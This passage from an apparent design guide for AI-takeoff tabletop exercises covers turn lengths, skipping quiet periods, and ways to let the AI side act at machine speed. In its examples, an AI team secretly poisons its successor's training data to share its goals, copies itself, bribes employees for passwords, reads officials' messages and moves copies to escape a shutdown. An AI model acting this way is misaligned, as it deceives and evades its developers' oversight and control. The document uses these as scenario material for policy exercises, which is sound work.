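| October–December 2027 | 50 | 12.5 years | 10 to 20 | 3.6 years |
| January–March 2028 | 50 | 12.5 years | 20 to 50 | 7.9 years |

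Suppose the government orders inspections in the first turn, and the inspectors work through the second and report at the end of it. On the fast curve, the company does 5.7 years' worth of research during that second turn, so the report may describe a system it no longer uses. On the slow curve, it does two years' worth. If the report comes too late on both curves, the government probably needs a different kind of oversight at either speed. If it comes too late only on the fast curve, the case for different oversight depends on assuming that curve is right, which nobody can currently check.

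One session on each curve isn't enough, because the effects of a group's caution could easily be mistaken for those of a slow takeoff. Running four sessions with different players, as RAND did for its crisis exercise, would allow two on each curve. That is still a small sample, but it would show whether groups on the same curve differ as much as groups on different ones. The facilitator shouldn't tell the players which curve they are on.

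Changing the speed of a takeoff scenario also means changing its story. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that making its takeoff twice as fast or slow would have been a lot of work. An exercise needs less rewriting if the designer prepares an undated briefing for each milestone and uses the progress curve to decide when the facilitator reads it out. The designer still has to account for politics. *AI 2027* takes nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. At half that speed, the story runs until September 2028, and the president has to decide, two months before an election, whether to pause.

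### When equal turns are the better choice

Equal turns work well when the multiplier hardly changes. Between early 2026 and March 2027 in the scenario, a three-month turn never holds more than about a year of research, so an exercise that ends when AI takes over coding doesn't need turns of different lengths. The first three turns of the slow curve are also manageable.

Turns of equal length also suit questions about slow institutions. An exercise on whether a legislature can pass a law and fund an agency before takeoff should follow the legislature's calendar, and players need to know how many turns remain until the next budget. Players can then receive AI progress as news at the start of each turn, as long as none of them plays someone who makes hour-by-hour decisions about it.

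Groups that repeat an exercise to compare results may accept that equal turns hide some events, because every facilitator then follows the same calendar. If facilitators choose the length of each turn, it is hard to tell whether two sessions ended differently because of the players or because one group got more chances to act.

Sometimes players should miss events between turns. A committee that meets every three months would learn about a takeoff much as players do in a game with equal turns. It would give its instructions and find out at the next meeting that the company had deployed two new systems. A designer who wants officials to see that their meeting schedule is too slow can keep the turns equal, provided that the discussion afterwards covers which decisions they missed.

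## Turns that cover less time as events speed up

Wargame designers varied turn length long before anyone simulated an AI takeoff, mostly to avoid playing through hours in which nothing happened. Their methods also work when events speed up.

### What wargamers worked out

Peter Perla, an analyst at the US Center for Naval Analyses, distinguishes three ways of handling time in wargames. *Wargaming Hybrid Warfare Part II*, by Mason, explains that in continuous time, commanders' orders become game actions in an unbroken stream. Many wargames in the defence industry work this way, which is realistic but requires somebody to track every movement in progress and work out the results. Incremental time divides the story into equal periods, such as ten turns of 12 hours. It is common in commercial games because players can run the sequence without a facilitator. Variable time speeds a game through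 periods when little is happening. In some games, players take turns spending action points, and a player with nothing worth doing can pass, so a quiet turn ends almost at once.

Continuous time could suit a single crisis meeting in a takeoff exercise. It would be hard to sustain for nine simulated months, because the facilitator would have to follow every team's projects while talking to all the teams. That leaves turns of equal or varying length.

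Perla, Markowitz and colleagues took up the subject in 2004, when the US Naval War College wanted new ideas about wargaming. They treat time as one of six dimensions a designer combines, along with space, forces, effects, information and command. The timing section of their report for CNA uses a game called *Road to Baghdad* to present a different view of time. They measure a game's realism by how closely the players' relationship to the game matches real commanders' relationship to a war. By that standard, a three-month turn is reasonable for a president following a slow trade dispute but poor for one in a crisis, who would get news every hour.

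Members of Wargame Developments, a society of wargame designers, describe a technique called variable-length bounds ("bound" is a wargaming word for a turn). If two armies obviously won't meet for 12 hours, the umpire moves the clock on by 12 hours and reassesses the situation then, instead of running twelve one-hour turns. The designers warn in their handbook that people find this hard to adopt because different parts of a force reach critical events at different times. They recommend keeping a standard slice of time and allowing several slices in one turn.

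That advice suits a takeoff exercise. With a standard slice of one week, a turn can last 26 slices early in the story, 13 later, and one at the height of a crisis. Because every budget and deadline is in weeks, the facilitator never has to convert units.

The computer game series *Civilization*, in which players lead a civilisation from 4000 BC to AD 2050, shortens its turns on a fixed schedule. In *Civilization Part 2*, Young (2020) calculates that if every turn covered ten years, the ancient era would last 350 turns, most of them empty, and the modern era would last 15, barely enough to build a submarine and cross the map with it. The designers instead made the first turns 40 years long, the classical ones 25 years and the modern ones a single year. In a standard game of 460 turns, the ancient era takes 75 and the modern era 190.

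Turns take longer to play as they cover fewer years. At the start, a player with one city and one military unit can get through a dozen turns in a minute. Near the end, the same player may be running dozens of cities, a research programme and a war, and one turn can take several minutes. A takeoff also brings more decisions per month as it goes on, but an exercise has to end by a set time, so its turns can't lengthen in the same way. It has to make room for the extra decisions mainly by having each turn cover less simulated time.

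In *Civilization*, turns cover less time as the game goes on, whatever the players do. If the players' government halted a training run in an exercise, a schedule based on dates would still shorten the turns even though nothing was speeding up. It is better to link turn length to events in the story, and there are at least three ways to do that.

### Equal AI progress in every turn

One rule gives every turn the same amount of AI research. The designer chooses that amount, measured by how long the research would take without AI help, and divides it by the progress multiplier:

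turn length = chosen progress ÷ progress multiplier

If each turn represents twelve months of research and the multiplier is 4, a turn covers three months of calendar time. The table applies the formula to four multipliers on or near the *AI 2027* curve, assuming each turn takes 30 minutes to play.

| Progress multiplier | Turn length | Compression ratio | Turn length if computing power counts too |
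|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | about 8,600 to 1 | 8 months |
| 4 | 3 months | about 4,300 to 1 | nearly 5 months |
| 10 | about 5 weeks | about 1,700 to 1 | about 9 weeks |
| 50 | about 1 week | about 340 to 1 | about 2 weeks |

The last column accounts for the half of AI progress that comes from computing power, which the multiplier doesn't speed up, so overall progress runs at the average of the multiplier and one. Designers who care about what the AI can do should probably use this column, while those who care about how quickly a company's research departments change should use the plain formula.

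The formula also assumes that the multiplier stays constant during the turn. In the scenario, it climbs from 10 at the end of June 2027 to 25 at the end of August, so a five-week turn starting at the end of June would contain about 16 months of research instead of 12. Using the multiplier expected halfway through the turn, about 12.5, gives a turn of 29 days, which contains almost exactly 12 months of research.

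Twelve months of research per turn is also too little for a fast takeoff played in one afternoon. On the scenario's curve, the nine months from April to December 2027 contain about 20 years of research, which would take 20 turns, or ten hours of play. It is easier to choose the number of turns first. With five turns, each covers four years of research. In calendar time on this curve, the first turn covers nearly five months, the second about six weeks, and the other three about four weeks each.

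The first turn in that schedule is too long. It runs from April to late August, so the government can give orders only once during the period when it might still set up inspections before the fastest research begins. Research progress is slower in those months than later, but political events may not be.

### Equal numbers of decisions in every turn

*The Turn Sequence* (2006), by a hobby designer, instead suggests setting a turn's length by the game's critical decision loop, roughly the time it takes someone to notice a change, decide what to do and act. GrogHeads' *Flashpoint Campaigns* describes a computer wargame that applies this idea to each side separately. In its example, West German headquarters need about 31 minutes per cycle of orders and Soviet headquarters need 18. Over three hours, the Soviet player could give orders ten times and the West German player about six.

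For a takeoff, the designer can list the decisions that matter to the question and set turn lengths so that each turn contains two or three of them. The last quarter of 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario has about six such decisions, from the leak of the memo about Agent-4 to the president's refusal of a treaty.

Two decisions per turn would mean three one-month turns. The equal-progress rule, at twelve months of research per turn, would divide the same quarter into about 13 one-week turns. With only six decisions, at least seven of those turns would have none.

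The clash is worst for slow institutions. Legislatures rarely pass a law in a week, so in a one-week turn the legislators can do little more than call a hearing or issue a statement. Four such turns take two hours to play and cover a month of the scenario. *The Turn Sequence* describes a similar experience, in which its author hated waiting with nothing to do and, during one game, went to the car for a book. Other players said such a wait was atypical, but it had happened in three of the four games he had played under those rules.

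Very short turns can also push senior players into junior work. Perla (1987), in *Design, Development, and Play of Navy Wargames*, warns that too much detail puts a player in the role of a lower-level commander and limits his ability to make decisions in his own role. A president who has a turn every week, but no presidential decisions to make in most of them, will start choosing which engineers to interview. Perla allows that a theatre commander may need to take over a smaller command for one engagement when there are few players, but calls this juggling of roles a tremendous challenge for the designer.

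The equal-progress rule can also make turns too long. Suppose the US and China negotiate over inspections for three months while the multiplier is still 2. A six-month turn would cover the opening offers, the walkout and the final text, so the players acting as diplomats would not get to play any of it. Setting turn length by the number of decisions would give the negotiation two or three turns, even though hardly any research took place.

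The designer has to count the important decisions before knowing what the players will do, and two designers reading the same scenario may disagree about which decisions are important. For example, a safety researcher's choice about whether to leak a memo is a major decision, but a list written from the White House's point of view might leave it out.

### The next event that somebody must answer

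The facilitator can also let the orders determine when the turn ends. Once all the teams have submitted their orders, the facilitator works out when each consequence would occur and ends the turn at the first one that a team would have to respond to.

Suppose the US government has ordered inspections that will begin in six weeks. The leading company has just started a ten-week training run, and Chinese spies are copying its model. The facilitator judges that the company will notice the theft after three weeks, so the turn lasts three weeks. The next turn opens with the company deciding whom to tell. Inspections are now three weeks away, and the training run has seven weeks left. If the company tells no one, the next event may be the inspectors' arrival three weeks later.

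Shortening the time each turn covers as events speed up lets players respond to each development before the story moves on, but nobody knows in advance how many turns the session will have. A cautious group might get through a year in four turns, while a group that keeps provoking its rivals might spend the whole afternoon on one month.

The facilitator needs a threshold for what counts as an event, because an AI system that takes a consequential step every ten minutes could keep the clock from advancing. A workable threshold might be to end the turn only when an event would make a team abandon its current plan. Even then, an event that is urgent for the company may not matter to the legislature, a difficulty that Wargame Developments points out.

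Mason suggests letting the player with the initiative decide whether a turn continues or ends. In a takeoff exercise, that player could be the leading company, since it knows, unlike the government, when its next model will be ready. The company would then have a strong incentive to end the turn just before inspectors arrived, so the facilitator would need to set a minimum turn length.

The three rules work best in combination. The designer can draft a schedule using equal progress, then lengthen any turn in which most teams have nothing to decide and split any turn that would cover a whole negotiation. Stopping at the next event is the most work for the facilitator and the hardest to plan around, so it is probably best kept for one or two crises. If nobody has anything to respond to for a long time, the facilitator can skip that period instead of stretching a turn over it.

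### What must change when the turns shrink

Many rules in an exercise set amounts per turn, such as money, research points, actions, or the odds that something goes wrong. These amounts are right for only one turn length, and the table shows how they should change when the length does. Its examples are the scenario's leading company, which spends $40 billion a year on computing power, a government that can take four major decisions a year, a data centre that takes nine months to build, and a 30 per cent chance per quarter that a secret leaks.

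| Turn length | Company's budget | Major government decisions | Turns to build the data centre | Chance of a leak in the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | $20 billion | 2 | 2 | 51% |
| 13 weeks | $10 billion | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| 5 weeks | $3.8 billion | 1 every two or three turns | 8 | 13% |
| 1 week | $0.8 billion | 1 every 13 turns | 39 | 3% |

Income is the simplest case. If a facilitator keeps giving the company $10 billion per turn after turns shrink to a week, its income is $520 billion a year, 13 times its real budget.

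Under the equal-progress rule, the leading company earns twelve months of research every turn, because turns get shorter as its research speeds up. At a multiplier of 50, a turn lasts about a week, and a facilitator who also multiplies the company's research points by 50 would mistakenly give it 50 years of research in that week. Every other team earns its own multiplier times the length of the turn. In the same one-week turn, a rival with a multiplier of 10 earns about ten weeks of research, and a university group without AI help earns one week.

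Action allowances can distort the story in either direction. If each team gets three actions per turn, a government that could do 12 things a year with three-month turns can do 156 with weekly ones. Members of Wargame Developments have noticed a similar effect in battle games with turns of two and a half minutes. These games reach a result after 10 to 20 turns, or 25 to 50 minutes of simulated time, though the historical battles would have lasted many hours. They blame designers for building up battles from their smallest details. In a takeoff exercise, the more likely cause is that players use every action they have, whether or not a real government would have been ready to act.

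*Civilization* does not adjust how far units move to match the length of a turn. An early military unit moves about one space per 40-year turn, so marching to a nearby camp, fighting there and coming home can take 240 years. Young calculates that the Lewis and Clark expedition, which crossed North America twice in three years, would have needed a thousand years at that speed. But Young also explains that faster units would spoil the game, because a player whose army could move 20 spaces in a turn could destroy an empire before the other player could respond.

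In the long early turns of a takeoff exercise, a company with a realistic number of actions can do so much that the other players can respond only to the finished result. *The Turn Sequence* describes a remedy from a game called *Alte Fritz*, in which one side makes up to half its move, the other side makes its whole move, and then the first side finishes. A takeoff exercise could do the same without shortening its six-month turns. The company would announce what it does in the first three months, the government would respond, and the company would then complete its orders.

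Half-finished projects cause the most mistakes. If the facilitator has written "three turns" next to a data centre that takes nine months, and the turns then shrink to five weeks, the data centre opens after 15 weeks instead of nine months. Writing down completion dates is safer. Some projects do take a fixed number of turns. If each turn covers twelve months of research at the old pace and the company's AI works at full speed, a safety project that would take human researchers two years takes two turns, whatever the multiplier. The facilitator can therefore keep two lists, one of research projects measured in months of old-pace work and one of everything that depends on builders, courts or elections, with completion dates.

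Shorter turns also affect the odds of accidents and leaks. If a 13-week turn carries a 30 per cent chance of a leak, and the facilitator keeps rolling at 30 per cent after switching to weekly turns, the chance of a leak over 13 weeks rises to 99 per cent. The weekly chance should be just under 3 per cent if the danger depends on how much time passes. The risk of an AI system escaping may instead depend on how much work the system does. In that case, the risk per turn should stay the same under the equal-progress rule, or even grow as the system becomes more capable.

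### Warnings, bias and lost dates

A sudden short turn warns players of a crisis, even in what Perla calls a "closed" game. In a closed game, a control group filters what each side hears and sometimes delays or distorts it, as happens in war.

Publishing the schedule in advance mostly removes the warning. If players have known since the morning that the fourth turn covers five weeks, they learn nothing when it arrives. They do learn from the schedule roughly when the designer expects the takeoff, but people who come to an exercise about a takeoff will expect one anyway. But a published schedule has the same defect as *Civilization*'s, because the turns keep shrinking even if the players succeed in slowing AI down.

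A fixed trigger is more flexible. The facilitator announces at the start that turns will shorten to five weeks when the leading company's multiplier reaches 10, and to one week when it reaches 50. If the players stop a training run and the multiplier falls, the turns get longer again. If each turn covers twelve months of research and the multiplier returns to 1, a turn would last a full year, so governments would get more done between rounds of orders. The designer will probably want to cap turns at six months, because otherwise a successful pause could use up the rest of the scenario in two turns.

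Unfortunately, when this trigger shortens the turns to five weeks, the Chinese team learns that the American company has reached a multiplier of 10, which the company may have been hiding. A trigger that everyone in the story could observe, such as the public release of a new model, avoids this, but the turns then stay long for a while after progress inside the company has sped up. Alternatively, the facilitator can collect the orders first and announce afterwards how much time has passed. This prevents players from adapting their orders to the length of the turn, but also from planning around it, so a team that intended to act "at the end of the quarter" may find that the quarter hasn't ended.

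Variable turns also give the facilitator more power over the story. The Wargame Developments handbook notes that many wargamers distrust an umpire who runs the game, because players can no longer check whether the results were fair. It replies that real wars aren't fair either. That is a good answer for a hobby game, but in an exercise that people will cite as evidence about AI policy, the facilitator's opinions could be presented as findings. A facilitator who thinks treaties are hopeless might, without meaning to, give the negotiators one turn for six months of talks and the companies a turn for every week of the race. The treaty would then fail, and the report would say that the players couldn't agree.

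Perla makes a related point about scenarios, which can restrict players so tightly that they have only one choice left. He advises making sure that the alternatives the game is meant to study are still open when the players choose. For turn lengths, this means writing down the trigger for shorter turns before the session and giving it to the players. The facilitator may still need to depart from it, for example when a coup starts in the middle of a three-month turn. Announcing and recording each departure, with the reason, lets others judge afterwards whether it favoured anyone.

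The last drawback is that players can lose track of the date. After turns of six months, three months, five weeks and one week, some will no longer know whether the election has happened. Russell's *Time Distortion in Wargames* describes *Shields & Swords II*, a series of battle games in which a turn stands for no particular period. Some wargamers consider this a serious breach of the designer's duty to keep a game's scale consistent. A medieval battle game can work without fixed turn lengths, but a takeoff exercise has elections, budgets and data centres due on particular dates, and players who lose track of them will make plans that can't work.

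A wall calendar clears up most of the confusion about how much time each turn covers. It can be a strip of paper marked in weeks, showing the election and every project's completion date, with a marker for the present. The facilitator moves the marker during the briefing and says something like, "It is Tuesday 7 September. This turn runs until 12 October." Players can then see before they write their orders that the inspectors will arrive during the turn but the new data centre won't be finished.

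## Skipping the quiet periods

Sometimes no team has anything to decide for months. For example, the government may have ordered inspections that can't begin before the summer, while the company is waiting for a training run to finish and the diplomats have agreed to meet in July. The facilitator can jump to July and describe the gap in a few minutes instead of spending a full turn on it.

A skip needs more care than a long turn because the facilitator decides nearly everything that happens during the skip, whereas in a long turn every team still discusses the situation and submits orders before the clock moves.

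Skips were routine in the political-military games that RAND ran during the Cold War. The blog post *Jones on free form gaming* (2007) describes how William Jones, who worked on these games for decades, handled time. In each move, game time stopped while each team wrote a full set of instructions. The control team then worked out the results and moved the clock to the next point it considered interesting. The players had no say in how far it moved. With this method, the control team knows what the teams have ordered, but not what they would want to do halfway through the skipped period.

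### The fast-forward, step by step

To give players that say, the facilitator first proposes a date and reads out what everyone in the story would expect to happen before then: "I'd like to move from 1 March to 1 July. The inspectors start on 1 June and the training run should finish on the 15th." With an exact date, a player who is planning something for May knows that it falls inside the gap.

Players then file standing orders. Each order needs a condition the character would find out about and an action the character could order. "If the inspectors report that a model has copied itself to an outside server, order the company to switch it off" is much clearer than "If things get dangerous, shut the model down," which leaves the facilitator to decide what counts as dangerous. Two or three orders per team are enough, because trying to cover every possibility will take longer than playing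 the skipped turn.

Players who can't think of any conditions can use the psychologist Gary Klein's "pre-mortem", described in *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009). A group imagines that a year has passed and its plan has ended in disaster, and each member writes down what went wrong. The full exercise takes about 45 minutes, but two minutes would be enough here. If a player writes "the company found a problem and didn't tell us", the team knows what its standing order should cover.

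Next, any player may use an interrupt. Before the jump, a player can ask for an earlier date, such as 1 May, and the clock moves to that date instead. During the jump, a player can stop the clock on hearing news that their character would act on. Whoever stops the clock has to give an order straight away, so that a nervous group doesn't halt at every headline. Nobody can move the clock back, because a player who hears in July that a rival stole the model would otherwise return to April to prevent the theft.

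The facilitator should narrate the skipped period one month at a time, pausing after each month so players can interrupt. If the announcement begins with "It is now July", nobody can interrupt anything that happened in April. When the narration reaches news that only one team would have, the facilitator gives it to that team on a slip of paper.

Finally, the facilitator moves the calendar marker, pays each team its income for the period and completes the projects that have come due. Standing orders that nobody has used or withdrawn stay in force. The whole procedure takes about ten minutes, while playing the same four months in eight-week turns of 32 minutes each would take about an hour.

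### Why calm is hard to recognise in a takeoff

A facilitator has to judge that a period is quiet before skipping it, but an AI that is hiding may get the most done while everyone else is calm. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 was already working against its developer before a whistleblower leaked the memo about it, and the weeks before the leak would have seemed calm to anyone in the White House.

Skipping ahead can also help human teams keep secrets. A government that is moving its best researchers into a closed laboratory would like several months to pass without anyone asking about them. If the facilitator asks the whole room whether anyone objects to a skip, the team with the most to hide will agree to it, and any team that objects reveals that it has plans for that period.

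Research continues while politics is quiet. With a progress multiplier of 10, a four-month skip covers more than three years' worth of research. Players who agree to skip a quiet spring may find AI systems in July that none of them has discussed.

One remedy is to have every team write a private action before each skip, even if it only writes "none". Because everyone is writing, nobody can tell who is acting secretly. The facilitator works out the results while narrating, and a player whose AI is secretly copying itself finds out whether it succeeded. Without this rule, a busy facilitator can easily forget about the AI until the skip ends.

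Before skipping ahead, the facilitator should also ask each team privately what it is doing in those months that it would want to steer, and what news would make it want to stop the skip. This takes only a minute per team. The facilitator should include teams that seem to have nothing going on, because otherwise a private conversation would suggest to the other players that a team is planning something.

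Finally, the designer can cap the length of a skip. A reasonable cap is the turn length that the equal-progress rule gives for twelve months of research, or six months if that is shorter. This allows a skip of up to four months at a multiplier of 3 but only a week at 50, when there is little reason to skip.

If every skip runs up to the cap, though, players can work out the multiplier. In a comment on Russell's *Player-Driven Time Pressures*, the wargame designer Brian Train mentions rules he has seen for miniatures games that advance the clock by a partly random amount, which he thinks captures how armies can do a lot or very little in the same interval. A facilitator could similarly roll dice for the length of each skip, up to the cap, before proposing the date. Players would then have less reason to suspect that something will happen on the date they skip to.

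### A four-month skip that stops in April

Suppose the story has reached 1 March. The teams are the US government, the leading American company, the Chinese government and the company's most capable AI. The company has a multiplier of 3 and spends $40 billion a year on computing power. It has just begun training its AI's successor, which should be ready on 15 June. Inspectors will start work on 1 June, and American and Chinese diplomats will meet on 1 July. The facilitator proposes jumping to 1 July, the latest date the cap allows.

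The government leaves a standing order to send in federal investigators if the company reports a security breach, and the company leaves one to hold back the new model if it fails its safety tests. For their private actions, the Chinese team tries to recruit one of the company's engineers, and the AI alters its successor's training data so that the successor will share its goals. All four teams agree to the jump.

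The facilitator gives the company's staff a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing the altered data, or about 34 per cent over the whole skip, and rolls for each month in advance. The staff notice on 14 April. The Chinese attempt will succeed in May.

In March, a senator demands hearings and chip prices rise, but nobody stops the clock. When the facilitator gets to April, the company's leader receives a slip saying that an engineer has found thousands of training documents that nobody at the company wrote. The company's standing order doesn't help, because there is no finished model to test, so the leader interrupts.

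| | 14 April, when the clock stops | 1 July, if nobody had stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Days since 1 March | 44 | 122 |
| Company's spending on computing power | $4.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Company's research, at the pace without AI | a little over 4 months | 12 months |
| Successor model | 62 days from completion | finished on 15 June |
| Inspectors | 48 days from starting | at work for a month |
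| Chinese recruitment of an engineer | hasn't happened yet | succeeded in May |

The facilitator settles events only up to 14 April, then runs a 15-minute turn. The other teams know that the clock has stopped but not why. The company cuts its AI's access to the training data, removes the documents and restarts the training run from the beginning, which moves the completion date to 29 July. It tells no one, so the government's standing order, which relied on the company to report the breach, never takes effect.

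The facilitator then proposes jumping the rest of the way to 1 July and goes round the teams again. The inspectors will now arrive at a company with something to conceal, and the diplomats will meet before the successor exists. This has taken about half an hour, roughly as long as one ordinary turn. If the facilitator had gone straight to July, they would have had to decide whether the company restarted the run, probably the most important decision of the four months.

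### Playing only separate moments

A designer can also avoid the procedure by choosing a few moments to play and writing everything between them in advance. Peter deLeon discussed this choice in a 1973 RAND paper, which the blog post *DeLeon* (2007) summarises. With a "scenario goad", the written scenario forces the teams to act. With a "control goad", the teams handle the early stages of the crisis themselves, and the control team prods them if they are too cautious. DeLeon thought the first approach suited less experienced players, such as students, because professionals know enough to bring a crisis to a head on their own.

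RAND nevertheless later used scripted crises with professionals, mainly because it wanted to compare them. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports on four series of exercises about the spread of nuclear weapons, run for the US Air Force with more than 200 officials, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and ended each stage by writing a memo recommending a decision.

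In the first stage, "The Day Of", a crisis changed the nuclear status quo, for instance because a hostile state with nuclear weapons was threatening its neighbours. In the second, "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The groups then went back months or years to "The Day Before" and discussed what the United States could do to make such a crisis less likely or less damaging.

The researchers had considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might unfold differently, making it hard to compare the groups' recommendations. Running the games would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch the players. They claimed to have found the main schools of thought in Washington, but not that their results were statistically representative.

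RAND later applied the method to attacks on computer networks in Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), *Strategic Information Warfare*. According to *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, a short brief on those exercises, participants took the threat far more seriously as they learned and argued about it. Their concern may well have been justified, but a group that spends its whole session inside a scripted crisis could also become more worried simply because the crisis has become easy to imagine. A designer can't tell from the discussion alone whether participants understand the threat better or just find it easier to imagine.

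Smith and colleagues say this method inspired RAND's two-turn exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI). At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks all the players to reconsider what they recommended in the first. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 27 player hours per run, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours.

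Two Moonshots was the first of these scenarios that RAND reported on. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs, in which a simulated National Security Advisor led a meeting of senior US officials. In the first turn, intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that it considered to be AGI and asked for direct government support.

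While the officials were discussing a Chinese project with a one-year deadline, an American company claimed to have reached the same goal first. Players in both turns had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

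### What players can learn from each form

Two Moonshots gave every group the same news, so differences between the groups' recommendations came mostly from the participants. In continuous play, a group that had put the company under strict supervision in the first turn might never have received the company's request for help. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, also accepted that his own games were poorly suited to rigorous comparison and could rarely follow a crisis from beginning to end. Separate moments also allow more depth, because officials with two situations in two hours can question an expert about each and argue over the options, instead of choosing three actions before the timer runs out.

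Skipping the quiet periods means players can't prevent the crisis they face or find out whether their advice would have worked. A group that recommends an agreement with China in the first turn of Two Moonshots gets the same update as one that recommends outspending China. A player who wants to bypass normal procedures never sees China's reaction. Many of the 1993 participants concluded that American policy should focus on keeping such crises from becoming possible, but players can't test that in a crisis that has already begun.

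The script also removes the opposing team, because everyone in a Day After exercise is on the same side. The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted on the blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*, thought a game needed at least two groups making decisions without access to each other's plans. Only then could it produce bluffs, misunderstandings and misread threats. In the April example, the government's order failed because the company kept quiet, and the players could discover that weakness only because different people were playing the two teams.

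Continuous play with skips is therefore the better choice for an exercise on whether inspections or a treaty could prevent a disaster, even though no two sessions will match. Playing separate moments suits an exercise on what officials would ask for on the worst day and whether different officials would ask for the same things.

A compromise is to write two versions of the second moment and let one decision in the first turn determine which one players get. If a group in Two Moonshots had offered American companies support, a company could later ask for protection against spies instead of money. Groups that took the same path would still be comparable. But three such decisions would need eight versions, and with only six runs, most versions would be played by one group or none.

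## Letting the AI side act at machine speed

In the April example, the AI got one private action for the four months that the facilitator proposed to skip, the same as every government and company. A real AI could take thousands of steps in that time. The person playing the AI needs more than one action, but the number and kind depend on what makes the AI fast.

### Thinking faster, running more copies and planning better

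People use "speed" for three different advantages. An AI can think faster than a person, so it finishes a series of steps sooner when each depends on the one before. Many copies of it can work on separate tasks at the same time. It can also make better plans, which succeed where a person's would fail no matter how long the person thought.

More copies, more thinking time and greater skill are separate advantages, and having one doesn't provide the others. A hundred copies of an AI can write to a hundred officials in an afternoon, but none of them can answer a reply before it arrives. A weak chess player given 50 times as long for each move will probably still lose to a grandmaster.

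The rules of an exercise should treat faster thinking, more copies, and better planning differently. Faster thinking should give the AI side more steps in a row, each taken after seeing the result of the last. More copies should let it give more orders in the same step. Better planning should give it better odds, better information, or help for the person playing it.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, each copy of Agent-4 does about four years of thinking in a month, and all the copies together do more than a million years. The month still yields only about four years' worth of research, because computing power for experiments runs short.

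### What still takes time

Computing power limits everything the AI does. An AI that sets 1,000 copies to look for security flaws has 1,000 fewer doing research. In the session of the *AI 2027* exercise in which China sought a pause, missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories then mattered more, because a month of their output equalled a larger share of what was left. If a facilitator gives an AI a dozen orders per turn because it runs many copies, it should lose most of those orders after a strike like that.

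Experiments and factories take time however fast an AI thinks. So does getting people to cooperate, though that delay is easier to miss. Suppose an AI wants to set up a company with a bank account and rented servers. A person might need 30 days, with ten spent working out what to do and 20 spent waiting for the bank, the landlord and the deliveries. Thinking 50 times faster cuts the ten days to about five hours, but the 20 days of waiting remain, so the AI is only about one and a half times as fast as the person. Enough copies could set up 100 companies at once, but each would still take about 20 days.

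The facilitator can sort the AI's orders into those that happen entirely inside computers and those that need a person, a delivery or a building, and be generous only with the first kind. An AI copying files between two servers it already controls, for example, doesn't have to wait for anybody. Intelligence Rising has a similar division. According to someone who played it, each team could take two actions per turn but could spend its research talent however it liked.

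### Extra orders and AI-only steps

The simplest way to speed up the AI is to let its player submit more orders than anyone else, perhaps six where each human team has two. This represents copies working in parallel but not faster thinking, because all six orders go in together and the AI can't use the result of one to write the next.

The facilitator's time soon limits how many orders the AI side can give. Ruling on a dozen orders at two minutes each would take 24 minutes of a 30-minute turn. A player of both The Endgame and an AI Futures exercise wished that the outcomes of creative strategies depended less on the quick rulings a game master has time to make.

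The AI's player can batch actions by writing one order instead of 100, such as "Offer money to 100 employees of chip companies in return for passwords." If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, an average of five employees will accept, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If each attempt also has a 2 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that somebody reports the AI is 87 per cent. The player therefore has to decide whether a nearly certain success is worth a high risk of discovery. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the facilitator might first roll for whether the approach works at all.

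A budget of computing power can replace the fixed number of orders. The tabletop roleplaying game The Treacherous Turn is built around one. Its players jointly control a single misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended), while the game master controls the humans who oppose it. According to *Web Tool*, a guide to the game's companion software, players use a "compute tracker" mostly in what the game calls long mode. It records, turn by turn, the computing points they spend, the computational actions the AI has begun and completed, and the passage of time in the story. How much the AI can do in a turn then depends on its hardware, so a designer who borrows the idea can easily show what happens when the AI captures or loses a data centre.

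The facilitator can let the AI learn and adapt within a turn by dividing the turn into several short steps that only the AI takes. The human teams submit their orders for the month, and the AI then acts, hears the result and acts again while those orders are being carried out. Giving the AI extra orders or a budget doesn't let it adapt this way.

The AI side takes its steps after the humans give their orders, but in the story the steps happen alongside those orders. Russell points out that in board wargames, when one player moves a whole army and then the other does, the two moves represent events that happened at roughly the same time. The match is imperfect because the second player is partly reacting to the first. That imperfection is useful in a takeoff exercise, since the AI would react to human actions while they were under way.

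AI-only steps fail when the other players have nothing to do. Four five-minute steps would leave a dozen people idle for 20 minutes. To avoid this, a second facilitator can take the AI's player aside while the other teams negotiate. Another problem is that the AI's player has only a few minutes to think about each step, which poorly represents an AI that thinks quickly.

### Reading orders and reacting at once

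The facilitator can let the AI's player read the other teams' orders before writing their own. This takes about two minutes and represents an AI that can read everyone's messages, or that predicts people well enough not to need to.

If the AI side sees every order, it will know about a decision that the president made in a closed room and told to one general. A fairer rule is to show it only the orders that pass through systems it could read. A government that kept the AI off its networks would then have some secrets from it, but a company whose managers draft their memos with its help would have none. Players can mark an order "in person" to hide it, and the facilitator can make those orders take longer, so teams have to decide how much convenience to give up for secrecy, as they would in reality. A participant in the AI Futures sessions thought that past a certain level of ability, everyone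 of strategic importance would have to take advice from AIs. If so, very few orders would remain hidden by the end of a takeoff.

The right to react at once is narrower. When the facilitator announces something that affects the AI, the AI's player may respond before it takes effect. For example, if the government orders an electricity company to cut power to a data centre, the AI sees the change in the company's scheduling system and moves its most important copies elsewhere.

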